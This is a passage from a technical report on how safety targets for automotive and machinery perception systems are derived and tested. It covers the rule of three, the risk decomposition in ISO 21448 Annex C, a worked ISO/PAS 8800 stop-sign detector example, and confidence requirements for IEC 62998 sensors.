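Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − a), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure bound:

n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − a)

For small a, ln(1 − a) is almost exactly −a, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so an error probability d of 5% requires about 3/a encounters. This is called the rule of three. A limit of 1% requires 299 encounters, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The error probability is the chance that a detector at the limit passes. The chance that a detector is unsafe after passing is different because it also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

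If events occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A test with no events must therefore last at least −ln d / λ hours, where d is the accepted error probability. Annex C of the standard uses this formula, which also gave the 30 million hours for the EU's indicative limit, or 1.8 billion kilometres at 60 km/h. A single event during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. With no events, reducing the error probability from 5% to 1% would raise it to 46 million, whereas a limit ten times lower would require ten times as much driving.

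The carmaker would also have to repeat most of this work after changing the system. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) notes that modifying almost any module would in principle mean starting the validation again. A carmaker that retrains its detector every few months could never finish validating the system. This is the main reason for deriving separate targets for the parts, which developers can test faster.

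### From deaths per hour to misses per encounter

The example in Annex C, as Putze and colleagues present it, splits the acceptance criterion into four factors:

A = R × P_E × P_C × P_S

A is the tolerable rate of a given harm, and R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour that leads to it. P_E is the probability that this behaviour occurs where it can do harm. P_C is the probability that nobody then regains control, and P_S is the probability that the resulting accident is as severe as the given harm. If A is 10⁻⁷ per hour and each probability is one in ten, R is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the failure-free test shrinks from 30 million hours to 30,000.

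This formula only limits the behaviour of the vehicle, so setting a limit for the detector takes a further step. The following allocation is illustrative, and all its inputs are assumed. A miss here means that the detector has not reported the pedestrian by the time normal braking should begin.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| A, tolerable deaths per hour for the vehicle | 10⁻⁷ |
| s, share of this risk reserved for missed pedestrians | 10% |
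| N, encounters per hour with a pedestrian in the car's path | 1 |
| q, chance that tracking or late braking still prevents the collision | 99% |
| F, chance that a collision kills the pedestrian | 10% |

The tolerable number of misses per encounter is

m = (A × s) / (N × (1 − q) × F) = 10⁻⁸ / (1 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵

The detector may therefore miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. At one encounter an hour, that is 300,000 hours of driving, a hundredth of the 30 million hours, and testers can collect encounters faster on busy streets. But the carmaker also needs evidence for s, N, q and F. The next table shows the effect of changing one of them at a time.

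| Change | Tolerable misses | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1% of the risk reserved instead of 10% | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Ten encounters an hour instead of one | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Half of collisions fatal instead of a tenth | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| Recovery in 90% of misses instead of 99% | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
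| Recovery in 99.9% of misses instead of 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The chance of recovery needs the most care, because the tolerable miss rate depends on how often recovery fails. Even a drop from 99% to 98% halves the tolerable miss rate, since recovery then fails twice as often. The chance of recovery is also hard to estimate, because glare that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next, and it may dazzle a second camera too.

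Putze and colleagues raise three objections to the formula in the annex that also apply to the illustrative allocation. The formula leaves out some of the conditions its probabilities depend on. For example, the chance of severe harm depends on what the car did wrong as well as on the loss of control. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, while several can lead to the same harm and count against the same allowance. In their example, a sheet of ice falls from a truck and injures someone in an automated car. The car may have followed too closely because it did not detect the ice, or it may have detected the ice falling and swerved badly.

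Their third objection concerns the assumption that engineers know the probabilities from field data. Data from human drivers may not apply, because the automated system affects the situations it meets. A car that prefers motorways will drive behind trucks more often and meet fewer pedestrians. Putze and colleagues propose an upper limit that adds up all known routes to the harm:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

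T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. Each probability depends on everything before it in the chain. The sum may count an accident twice if two routes overlap, which makes the limit cautious. But it holds only if the developers have identified every route, so it does not cover unknown scenarios. It also requires evidence for many more numbers, and the team left how to obtain them for future work.

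### A statistical argument for one environment

Clause C.6.3.2 of Annex C also gives an example of a statistical safety argument. According to Patel and Jung, the example assumes a single environment and does not cover others.

Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian per million encounters in dry weather and 100 per million in rain. If it rains during 5% of encounters, the average is about 6 misses per million, which meets the illustrative target of 10 per million. In a city where it rains during 20% of encounters, the same detector averages about 21 misses per million, which is above the target.

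Setting a separate target for each condition would solve this problem, but it takes far more data. To show that the detector meets the limit of one in 100,000 in rain, the carmaker needs 300,000 failure-free encounters in rain. If 5% of encounters in ordinary driving are rainy, collecting that many would take six million encounters. Developers can also record more in bad weather. A later case tests whether a detector that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another.

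### A stopped car and fourteen missed frames

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) carried out such a decomposition with a real detector. They used PointPillars, a network that finds objects in laser point clouds, and KITTI, a set of recordings made in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer weather. They examined one hazard, in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, stops detecting it and interrupts its braking for too long.

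Their calculation had five steps:

1. They used physics and simulation to find the shortest dangerous interruption, 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames per second. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, gives up a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames.
2. They measured how often the detector missed the vehicle ahead. The rate was 5.2% in 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% in 67 frames of crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%.
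3. They calculated the probability of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach, treating misses as independent. It was 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones.
4. They weighted the two results by how often such scenes occur, with at most 4.3% of them crowded. This gave about 10⁻⁴ per approach.
5. They assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection, once per 500 metres. Multiplying by this exposure, 0.0022 per frame, gave an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

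This last figure is a probability per frame, though it is similar in size to an acceptable hourly rate. At 36,000 frames per hour, the limit is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. The true rate may be much lower, because the calculation counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash. Even so, the result falls far short of showing that the detector is safe enough.

Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the calculated risk, although the detector missed fewer vehicles in them. This is because the sample had only 67 crowded frames, so the team had to allow for a miss rate of 11% instead of the measured 4.5%. At 4.5%, the probability of 14 misses would be about one in ten million instead of two in a thousand. In this case, recording more crowded scenes could reduce the calculated risk more than improving the detector would.

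The assumption of independent misses matters even more. Salay and colleagues consider it suitable for typical cars, but they warn that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. Reversing the calculation, to get from a limit on crashes to a limit for the detector, shows the effect. Suppose the vehicle is allowed one such crash in ten million hours. At 40 km/h it makes 80 approaches an hour, so at most one approach in 800 million may end in a crash. If misses are independent, the detector may miss the other car in about 3% of frames, but if it never recovers from a miss, it may fail in only one approach in 800 million. Real detectors lie between these extremes, and developers have to measure how long their misses last.

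Other researchers start at different points in the chain. In *Acceptance Criteria, Validation Targets and Performance Targets*, Hofmeister and Kinalzyk (2023) trace the acceptance criterion through to performance targets in a development process that follows ISO 21448. Patel and Jung report that Reisgys, Joos and Fricke (2025) break quantitative risk criteria down into targets for verification and validation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that the standard offers "minimal quantitative guidance", so in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* they derive perception requirements from a model of collision severity. Vaicenavicius and colleagues, whose work ISO lists in the standard's bibliography, combine separate statistics on perception and on operating conditions, so that a carmaker can reuse one set when the other changes.

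### Are the numbers guesswork?

A fair objection to such an allocation is that it makes guesses look like measurements. The acceptance criterion is already open to doubt. *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022), a paper on SOTIF analysis, notes that developers usually base it on average deaths or crashes per mile or hour, and questions whether these averages reflect acceptable risk. An average over all roads and drivers may be a poor standard for a shuttle on a quiet campus.

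The intermediate factors add further uncertainty. If the four assumptions below the acceptance criterion in the illustrative allocation were each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the target would be wrong by a factor of 81. A developer under pressure could also adjust the assumptions until the detector passes. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, raising the assumed chance of recovery from 99% to 99.9% makes it pass.

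*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) argues that full statistical evidence for a whole system is usually neither available nor required, and that safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest. BMW appears to have worked this way. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the approval of the company's first system that lets drivers stop watching the road until it prompts them to take over. The framework combines qualitative and quantitative methods, including Bayesian data analysis.

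Herd and colleagues also propose a way to replace initial guesses with data. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy night with little wind, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. For n observations, they calculate the remaining uncertainty as

u = W / (n + W)

where W is the weight of the initial assumption, typically 2 when the only outcomes are success and failure. With 18 observations u is 0.1, and with 1,998 it is 0.001. They then weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs and update both as vehicles collect data. In a trial with a camera-based detector, this revealed weak situations and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

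However, a low value of u does not show that a detector meets a demanding target. By the rule of three, 1,998 independent observations without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 670. The method is better at showing where evidence is missing than at providing evidence about very rare failures.

Developers can also test some of the assumptions directly. Traffic recordings show how often pedestrians cross a vehicle's path, and accident data show how often collisions at a given speed are fatal. To estimate the chance of recovery, Salay and colleagues suggest inserting misses at random into simulated drives and counting the crashes. The simulated misses would have to last as long as real ones, or the test would overestimate the chance of recovery.

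The objection is therefore strong when a carmaker treats its allocation as evidence, but less so when it uses the allocation to decide what to measure. Without an allocation, the carmaker would still rely on assumptions about recovery and exposure, but an assessor could not see or challenge them. A good safety case should state the range of each assumption and show that the detector meets its target even at the unfavourable end.

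### The second edition

ISO has begun to revise the standard, but the 2022 edition remains current until the new one appears. The revision started on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists a working draft whose study began on 3 July 2026. The summary in ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* repeats the scope of the 2022 edition and does not indicate whether the new one will define performance targets or extend the statistical example to several environments.

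## ISO/PAS 8800 applied to a stop-sign detector

The calculation in the annex to ISO 21448 at best gives a limit on how often a detector may miss something. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the next step, in which developers turn such a limit into requirements for a trained model, its data and its tests. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), as the specification is titled, tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It applies to object detectors and also to AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

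The specification leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to the older standards, so its process starts from safety requirements that someone has already derived. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, calls these requirements a precondition. Werling and colleagues, who wrote BMW's safety framework, criticise this, arguing that nobody has yet broken the acceptance criterion down into error rates for the AI component in systems that let the driver stop watching the road.

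In January 2025 BSI published a worked example by Richard Hawkins, who researches safety cases at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a stop-sign detector from its safety requirements to its verification. It covers only some of the specification's requirements and one round of development.

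### What the developer must do

The table condenses the specification's binding "shall" clauses, as Hawkins lists them.

| Stage | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Define the input space. Trace each refined requirement to a safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of errors. Justify that the refined requirements are reasonable. |
| Limits | Tell the developers of the surrounding system if the AI does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them in only part of the input space. |
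| Design | Justify the choice of AI method. Analyse whether the AI system's outputs can meet the safety requirements. Assess differences between the development computer and the one in the vehicle. |
| Data | Plan how to collect, check and maintain the data. Look for gaps that could lead to a breach of the safety requirements. |
| Verification | Test the components and the integrated AI system. Give each component test pass/fail criteria, and cover the requirements within the input space. |
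| Validation | Confirm that the original safety requirements hold once the AI is part of the larger system. |

The input space is everything the detector may receive. Hawkins describes it by the roads, weather and light in which the car will drive, and by technical properties of the images, such as resolution.

The duty to report limits matters most when a detector works well in general but poorly in certain conditions, such as dense fog. Once the vehicle's developers know about the limit, they can add a sensor or keep the car off foggy roads. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the specification to software that estimates a battery's charge, describes repeated feedback of this kind between the AI system and the safety concept around it.

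The developer collects the results in an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI system. Further clauses cover monitoring after release, which is discussed in a later case in this report.

Other parts of the specification are advice. Abbaspour and colleagues report that it recommends deriving the AI safety requirements from several inputs, including the safety analyses and the insufficiencies that appear during operation. The specification has about three pages on requirements that manage uncertainty (9.5.2) and one page on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design" (9.5.5). ISO's draft of August 2024 covers confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification in Annex G and typical performance metrics in Annex H, both informative (not binding). None of the binding requirements that Hawkins lists prescribes a metric, an error rate, a sample size or a confidence level, and none would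 prevent a developer from using uncalibrated confidence scores.

### Three requirements for a stop sign

In the use case, software first prepares each camera image and may reject it, for example because it is too dark or the sensor has dead pixels. A rejection can trigger a safe state. In accepted images, the detector draws a box around each sign and labels its type. An object database combines these results with information from other channels, and a decision component chooses what the car does.

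Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing it by the number of stop signs the car will pass in that distance gives the allowed probability of missing any one sign. The system architect then works out how many frames with a detection the car needs for a safe response, and how far from the sign it must start braking. The result is three safety requirements:

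- The detector must find stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report one in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The second requirement is a paraphrase. The original wording is that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which could also be read as forbidding only false detections with a confidence score above 99%. A pass/fail test would need clearer wording.

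Hawkins gives no figures for the permissible misses, the expected number of signs, the frame rate or the number of detections that the decision component needs. A reader therefore can't recalculate the 95% or work out how many missed signs per 1,000 miles it implies.

### A missed frame and a missed sign

Two detectors that each miss 5% of frames both meet the 95% requirement, but one can miss far more signs than the other. Suppose the camera records ten frames of a stop sign before the car has to brake, and one detection is enough to make it stop. If a detector's misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the detector instead finds a sign either in every frame or in none, it misses 5% of signs.

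| Pattern of misses | Share of frames missed | Signs missed in all ten frames | Missed signs per 1,000 miles, if the car passes 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses independent | 5% | 1 in 10 trillion | Practically none |
| 1% of signs never found, other misses independent | 5% | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 5% of signs never found, no other misses | 5% | 1 in 20 | 10 |

The lower rows are more realistic for difficult signs. Hawkins's own list of difficult conditions includes half-hidden and severely damaged signs. Damage looks much the same in every frame, and a branch may cover the sign throughout the approach.

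Counting frames also gives too much weight to the signs that the detector finds. A car that drives past a missed stop sign at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres in about 6 seconds. A car that detects the sign might take 8 seconds to brake and then wait for 10, during which the sign fills a large part of the image and is easy to detect. Suppose the detector misses 13 of 100 signs in every frame and finds the other 87 in every frame. The missed signs account for 78 of the 1,644 seconds recorded, or 4.7% of frames, so the detector meets the requirement even though the car drives through 13% of the stop signs.

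A requirement per sign would avoid both problems. It could limit the share of stop signs that the detector fails to report before the car must begin to brake. Hawkins calculates such a probability while deriving the 95% figure. It would have been safer to keep that probability as a requirement and use the per-frame rate only as a guide during development.

### Phantom stop signs

With a camera that records 30 frames a second, a false detection rate of 1% per frame would produce 18 false stop signs a minute. A car that braked for each one would be undrivable, so the requirement makes sense only if the decision component ignores brief detections.

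Suppose the car reacts only to three detections in a row. At a 1% false detection rate, if the errors are independent, three in a row begin in one frame in a million, or about once every nine hours of driving. But Hawkins says a detector may mistake objects such as trees and advertising boards for stop signs, and a board that resembles a sign in one frame will probably resemble it in the next. A 1% rate amounts to 36 seconds of false detections an hour. If each mistaken object stays in view for six seconds, the car detects six false stop signs an hour, and waiting for three frames removes none of them.

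Hawkins mentions that the car could also use its GPS location to judge how likely a stop sign is. The requirement for the detector then depends on how often the map is wrong, and the safety case must also include evidence of the map's error rate.

### One score for three requirements

To train and test the detector, Hawkins replaces the three requirements with a single requirement that the mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs be at least 0.90. Hawkins reasons that mAP reflects missed signs, false detections and box position, so a suitable minimum represents an acceptable trade-off among them.

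The weakness is that a good result on one requirement can offset a breach of another. The detectors below are hypothetical, and the calculation uses the simple version of average precision, with false detections spread evenly over the confidence scores.

| Test frames | Signs found | False detections in frames without a sign | Average precision | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a sign | 92% | None | 0.92 | Passes, but misses too many signs |
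| 1,000 with a sign, 1,000 without | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | Passes, with five times the allowed false detections |
| 1,000 with a sign, 100,000 without | 95% | 0.9% | 0.49 | Fails, although it meets both limits |

The last row shows that the score also depends on the mix of test images. Most frames from a normal drive contain no stop sign, so a realistic test set produces many more false detections for each real sign. A developer could raise the score simply by removing frames without a sign.

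Averaging over classes could hide an even larger failure. If a tester calculated mAP over all 43 sign classes in Hawkins's data, a detector that scored 0.95 on 42 of them and never found a stop sign would still score 0.93.

The developers use some of this information again when they choose among trained models. Hawkins has them pick the model with the best trade-off between false detections and misses, considering how each kind of error affects the vehicle. This helps them compare models, but it doesn't show that the chosen model meets either limit.

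Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, propose a single score that treats errors differently depending on the object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and on the damage a collision could cause. This score would be a better guide than mAP to which misses matter, but developers would still have to check each of the three limits separately at the threshold used in the car.

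### Metres and overlapping boxes

The position requirement is the hardest to translate, because mAP uses the intersection over union (IoU) between the predicted box and the true box in the image. Hawkins does not state the IoU threshold.

IoU is stricter than necessary for sideways errors. If a stop sign is 75 cm wide, shifting its box by 25 cm at the sign's distance reduces the IoU to 0.5, and shifting it by 1.2 metres leaves no overlap.

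A system with one camera may estimate the distance to a sign from the size of its box, since a sign twice as far away appears half as wide. At 80 metres, a box centred on the sign can be 29% too small in each direction and still have an IoU of 0.5. The system would then put the sign at 113 metres. A box that is too large, with the same IoU, would put it at 57 metres. Keeping the distance error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97. A laser scanner or map could supply the distance instead, but then mAP would not measure the distance error.

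Hawkins recognises that the developer has to justify this step. The proposed check is to calculate distances from the video and show that a box whose IoU breaks the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. This is the wrong way round, because the safety argument needs every sign placed too far from its true position to fail the test. The check would show only that signs failing the test are badly placed, so other badly placed signs could still pass.

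### German images for British roads

The data are about 52,000 camera images from German roads, covering 43 classes of traffic signs, but the car is meant to drive in the United Kingdom. Hawkins sets five data requirements and describes how the developers check each one.

| Requirement | How the developers check or meet it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | The cameras differ, but have comparable performance and the same resolution |
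| All signs occur on UK roads | They remove images of signs that don't |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | They train the labellers and check random samples |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of images | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer images of speed limits |
| The images cover every viable combination of the listed conditions | They add synthetic images where real ones are too few, such as in heavy rain |

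Removing German signs does not add those that only the UK uses, so it cannot by itself satisfy the fourth requirement.

The last requirement is very hard to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes, one image of each would take about 74,000 images, more than the whole dataset contains. Some combinations may not be viable, but most would still have few images or none, and one image is far too few to estimate an error rate.

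The developers therefore generate images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. They check random samples of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. They also alter existing images for verification where they can't obtain real ones. Artificial images make rare conditions easier to test, but success on artificial rain is evidence about real rain only if the detector behaves similarly in both. If the same generator produced images for training and verification, the detector could also have learned the generator's peculiarities.

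### Haze up to 0.5

The detector is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins tests it with a method called DeepCert and reports that the selected model keeps the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The use case includes no measurement of human drivers for comparison. It also does not define the fog levels "low", "medium" and "high", so it is unclear whether 0.5 covers the whole required range.

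Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, define haze by blending each pixel with a fog colour:

x′ = (1 − ε) x + ε C

Here x is the original pixel, C is the fog colour and ε is the haze level. At ε = 0.5, each pixel is half original and half fog, so the contrast between the sign and its background is halved. At ε = 1, the image is a single colour.

The formula applies the same haze to the whole image, as Paterson and colleagues acknowledge, but real fog hides distant objects more. In evenly dense fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, a sign 80 metres away keeps half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres, but only 9% when visibility is 100 metres, which corresponds to a haze level of 0.91. By this estimate, the reported pass covers light fog at the required distance but provides little evidence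 about dense fog.

DeepCert was also built for classifiers, which label an image and don't have to find the sign first. In one experiment, Paterson and colleagues applied it to 32-by-32-pixel images of German speed signs. They raised or lowered the haze in each image to narrow down the level at which the classifier first went wrong, then plotted accuracy against haze. One of their classifiers is called 3B, nearly the same name as Hawkins's selected detector, "Model 3b". An assessor would want to know whether the haze result comes from the detector itself and how the developers adapted the method to measure mAP.

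The method can also formally prove that no haze level up to a given value changes a classifier's answer for a particular image. Paterson and colleagues tried this on 30 images with each of their two simplest models, and the results agreed with ordinary tests. Such proofs work only for certain kinds of network and cover only the images examined.

Passing a test in haze is weak evidence that a detector will work in other conditions. In the same experiments, a model that was relatively robust to haze did badly when the contrast changed. Hawkins includes difficult combinations in the verification data, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, but reports a result only for haze.

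### How many signs would be enough

The use case gives neither the size of the verification set nor a confidence bound for any result. Hawkins requires people outside the development team to create the set, which matters because the developers train many candidate models. If 100 models were all exactly at the permitted limit, and each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about five would pass. Fresh data make it unlikely that the selected model passed by such luck.

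The zero-failure bound applies to a limit on misses. To support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the developers could test 59 independent signs without a miss, or 1,000 with at most 38 misses. Frames from the same approach do not count as separate signs, and Patel and Jung make the same point about frames from one recording.

The original safety target will probably require more test data. If the car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one, its allowed miss rate is 0.5%. Showing that it meets this rate with 95% confidence takes 598 independent signs without a miss. If the German set is divided equally among classes, it has about 1,200 stop-sign images. The developers reserve a fifth of these, roughly 240, for internal tests, and some may show the same sign.

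A limit on mAP needs a different calculation, because mAP is not a simple proportion of successes. Testers could resample whole drives many times and measure how much the score varies. Without an allowance for this variation, a detector whose true score is slightly below 0.90 would pass nearly half the time.

Hawkins adds extra images from the extremes of each condition, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. But the error rate on such a set does not estimate the error rate on the road unless the developers weight each condition by how often the car will meet it.

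### Should the specification set the numbers?

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements for the process or product because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. It therefore concentrates on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument". This is reasonable, since a single legal miss rate would not work for all detectors either.

In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, a talk by the firm Critical Systems Labs, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) call the specification a significant step forward and suggest that other industries use it until they have guidance of their own. They think its strength is that it does not simply patch AI into conventional methods. They also note that confidence in a trained model depends heavily on adequate testing, which makes it more important for each project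 to say how much testing is adequate.

Hawkins's example deserves some of the same leniency, because it is meant to show how the documents and activities fit together. Hawkins expects a real project to repeat each stage many times. The developers might then add requirements, improve the data or ask to restrict the detector's use to lighter fog.

The specification can leave the limit on missed signs to the developer and still require a justification that the refined requirements are reasonable. An mAP of 0.90 does not ensure that the detector meets any of the three safety requirements it replaces, so an assessor could reject that substitution under the specification's rules. The developers could fix this fairly simply by testing missed signs, phantom signs and position errors separately, each with its own limit and confidence bound.

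A binding rule on statistics could require developers to state what they count as one independent observation, how many they tested and how uncertain the result is. Assessors could then compare safety cases, and the rule would not have to set any target error rate.

### From specification to standard

ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, but the 2024 edition remains available. On 16 March, ISO abandoned the proposal for another publicly available specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), which would have set general requirements.

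ISO continued this work on 7 October by registering two parts of a full international standard, ISO 8800. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to set general requirements for any AI technology or application, and later parts can add detail for machine learning. The committee appears to have chosen a full standard over another temporary specification.

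The same committee began two related technical reports on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) covers a subject on which the current specification has about one page of guidance and an informative annex. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) concerns worked examples like BSI's. Because they are technical reports, neither will bind a carmaker on its own.

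## IEC 62998: safety sensors that must state their own confidence

Sensors on machinery, like those in cars, can fail to detect a person even when they are working properly. The IEC 62998 series covers sensors that protect people from machines. Unlike ISO/PAS 8800, it sets minimum probabilities that a sensor's output is correct, but the figures are not public.

### What the older sensor standard covers

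Factories have long used light curtains and laser scanners to stop a machine when someone reaches into it. The standard for this equipment is IEC 61496, which IEC (2019) describes as clear but limited. It covers specific technologies, such as optical sensors, that detect parts of adult bodies by their shape and reflectivity under typical indoor conditions.

A delivery robot on a pavement needs more than this because it operates in rain and low sun, and around children. It may use radar or ultrasound, and may have to tell a person from a bush or combine data from several sensors. General functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 allow these sensors and functions, but according to IEC they give too little guidance to prevent a sensor from missing the specified object in certain environmental conditions.

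IEC published a technical specification, IEC TS 62998-1, to fill this gap. According to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the specification applies when a sensor protects people and no product standard contains all the necessary provisions. It can also be relevant outside factories, for example in agriculture or metro stations. In public places, the sensor may have to detect wheelchairs and walking sticks as well as people.

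### Performance classes and confidence

The specification grades sensors by performance class. The machine builder first determines the level the safety function needs, either as a SIL or as a performance level (PL). ISO 13849 grades PLs from a to e, with e the most demanding. The builder then looks up the minimum sensor class for that level. For example, a function at PL b needs a sensor of at least class B.

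The specification uses several terms for what a sensor can do and how certain its output is. The examples here use a laser scanner on a small robot, with illustrative figures for uncertainty and probability.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection capability | Ability to detect within the limits stated by the manufacturer | Finds objects of at least 40 × 40 mm that reflect at least 5% of the light |
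| Dependability | Ability to do so as and when required | Still finds them in the rain |
| Measurement uncertainty | Spread of the values that the true distance could have | Standard deviation of 30 mm |
| Coverage probability | Probability that the true value lies within a stated interval | 99.9% for 1,000 ± 99 mm |
| Decision probability | Probability that a decision is right | 99.9% for "person in the zone" |
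| Confidence information | Information about accuracy, uncertainty or probability that accompanies the output | The interval or the probability |

The specification's key numbers are in two tables. One limits how often environmental influences may cause a dangerous loss of detection, and the other sets the minimum coverage or decision probability. IEC's free preview shows only the titles of these tables, so readers cannot check what probability class B requires without buying the document.

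An annex gives limits on the loss of detection, calculated from assumed demand rates (how often the machine needs the safety function). A simplified example shows why the demand rate matters. Suppose heavy rain blinds a sensor for three seconds in every 100 hours and the sensor does not detect the problem. If one person an hour steps in front of the machine, independently of the rain, the sensor misses someone about 8 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, just below 10⁻⁵, the upper limit for dangerous failures per hour at PL b in ISO 13849. With ten people an hour, the rate would be far above that limit.

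A sensor that detects the rain can instead report low confidence or a fault, so that the machine can slow down or stop. This loses some working time but puts nobody in danger.

### Adding the uncertainty to the protective distance

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020), a technical report with examples for the specification, describes two mobile robots on a university campus and container-handling equipment in a harbour. One robot carries mail, weighs 30 kg, works in daylight and drives at up to 700 mm/s. Its two laser scanners have a range of 7 metres and its depth camera has a range of 4 metres. Each sensor responds within 0.05 seconds.

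The robot slows to 300 mm/s within 0.5 seconds when a person enters its outer zone, and stops within another 0.2 seconds if they enter the inner zone. The report assumes that people approach at no more than 800 mm/s.

These figures are the distances at which the robot must start braking to stop before the person reaches it. The calculation assumes steady braking in both phases, with no gap between them, and ignores control-system delays.

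| Movement | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robot before the sensor responds | 700 mm/s × 0.05 s | 35 mm |
| Robot slowing to 300 mm/s | 500 mm/s on average × 0.5 s | 250 mm |
| Robot stopping | 150 mm/s on average × 0.2 s | 30 mm |
| Person walking towards it | 800 mm/s × 0.75 s | 600 mm |
| Total | | 915 mm |

With a perfect sensor, the robot could wait until the person was 915 mm away. A real sensor may report 1,000 mm when the true distance is 900 mm. The robot should therefore brake as soon as the near end of the coverage interval reaches 915 mm. In other words, it adds half the width of the interval, U, to its protective distance:

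S = 915 mm + U

If the errors are normally distributed, U is a multiple of their standard deviation, which is assumed here to be 30 mm. Only readings that are too long are dangerous, so half of the errors outside the interval are harmless.

| Coverage probability | U | Braking starts at | Person nearer than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 mm | 974 mm | 1 reading in 40 |
| 99.9% | 99 mm | 1,014 mm | 1 in 2,000 |
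| 99.999% | 133 mm | 1,048 mm | 1 in 200,000 |

If errors follow a normal distribution, moving from 95% to 99.999% adds only 74 mm. But real sensors can produce large errors more often than that distribution predicts, for example when a beam passes the edge of a coat and hits the wall behind. To support 99.999% by testing, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 independent readings with none outside the interval. Conformal prediction, used for railway signals in a later case in this report, does not assume a normal distribution.

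The assumed walking speed has a larger effect than the sensor's uncertainty. Many people walk at about 1,400 mm/s, and using that speed would increase the protective distance without U from 915 mm to 1,365 mm. IEC notes that its lower speed assumes people behave in a particular way on this campus, where signs tell them not to run near the robots. Even excellent confidence information from the sensor would not protect someone who ignored the signs.

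The specification also needs a limit on the loss of detection, because a coverage interval does not protect a person the sensor misses.

### Yes-or-no outputs and combined sensors

Some sensors report only whether someone is in a zone. Testers can place people in the zone and count how often the sensor detects them, but this does not directly give the probability that an "empty" output is right. Suppose a sensor misses one person in 100 and never raises a false alarm. About one "empty" output in 10,000 is wrong if the zone is occupied 1% of the time, rising to about one in 100 if it is occupied half the time. The decision probability for "empty" therefore depends on where the customer installs the sensor.

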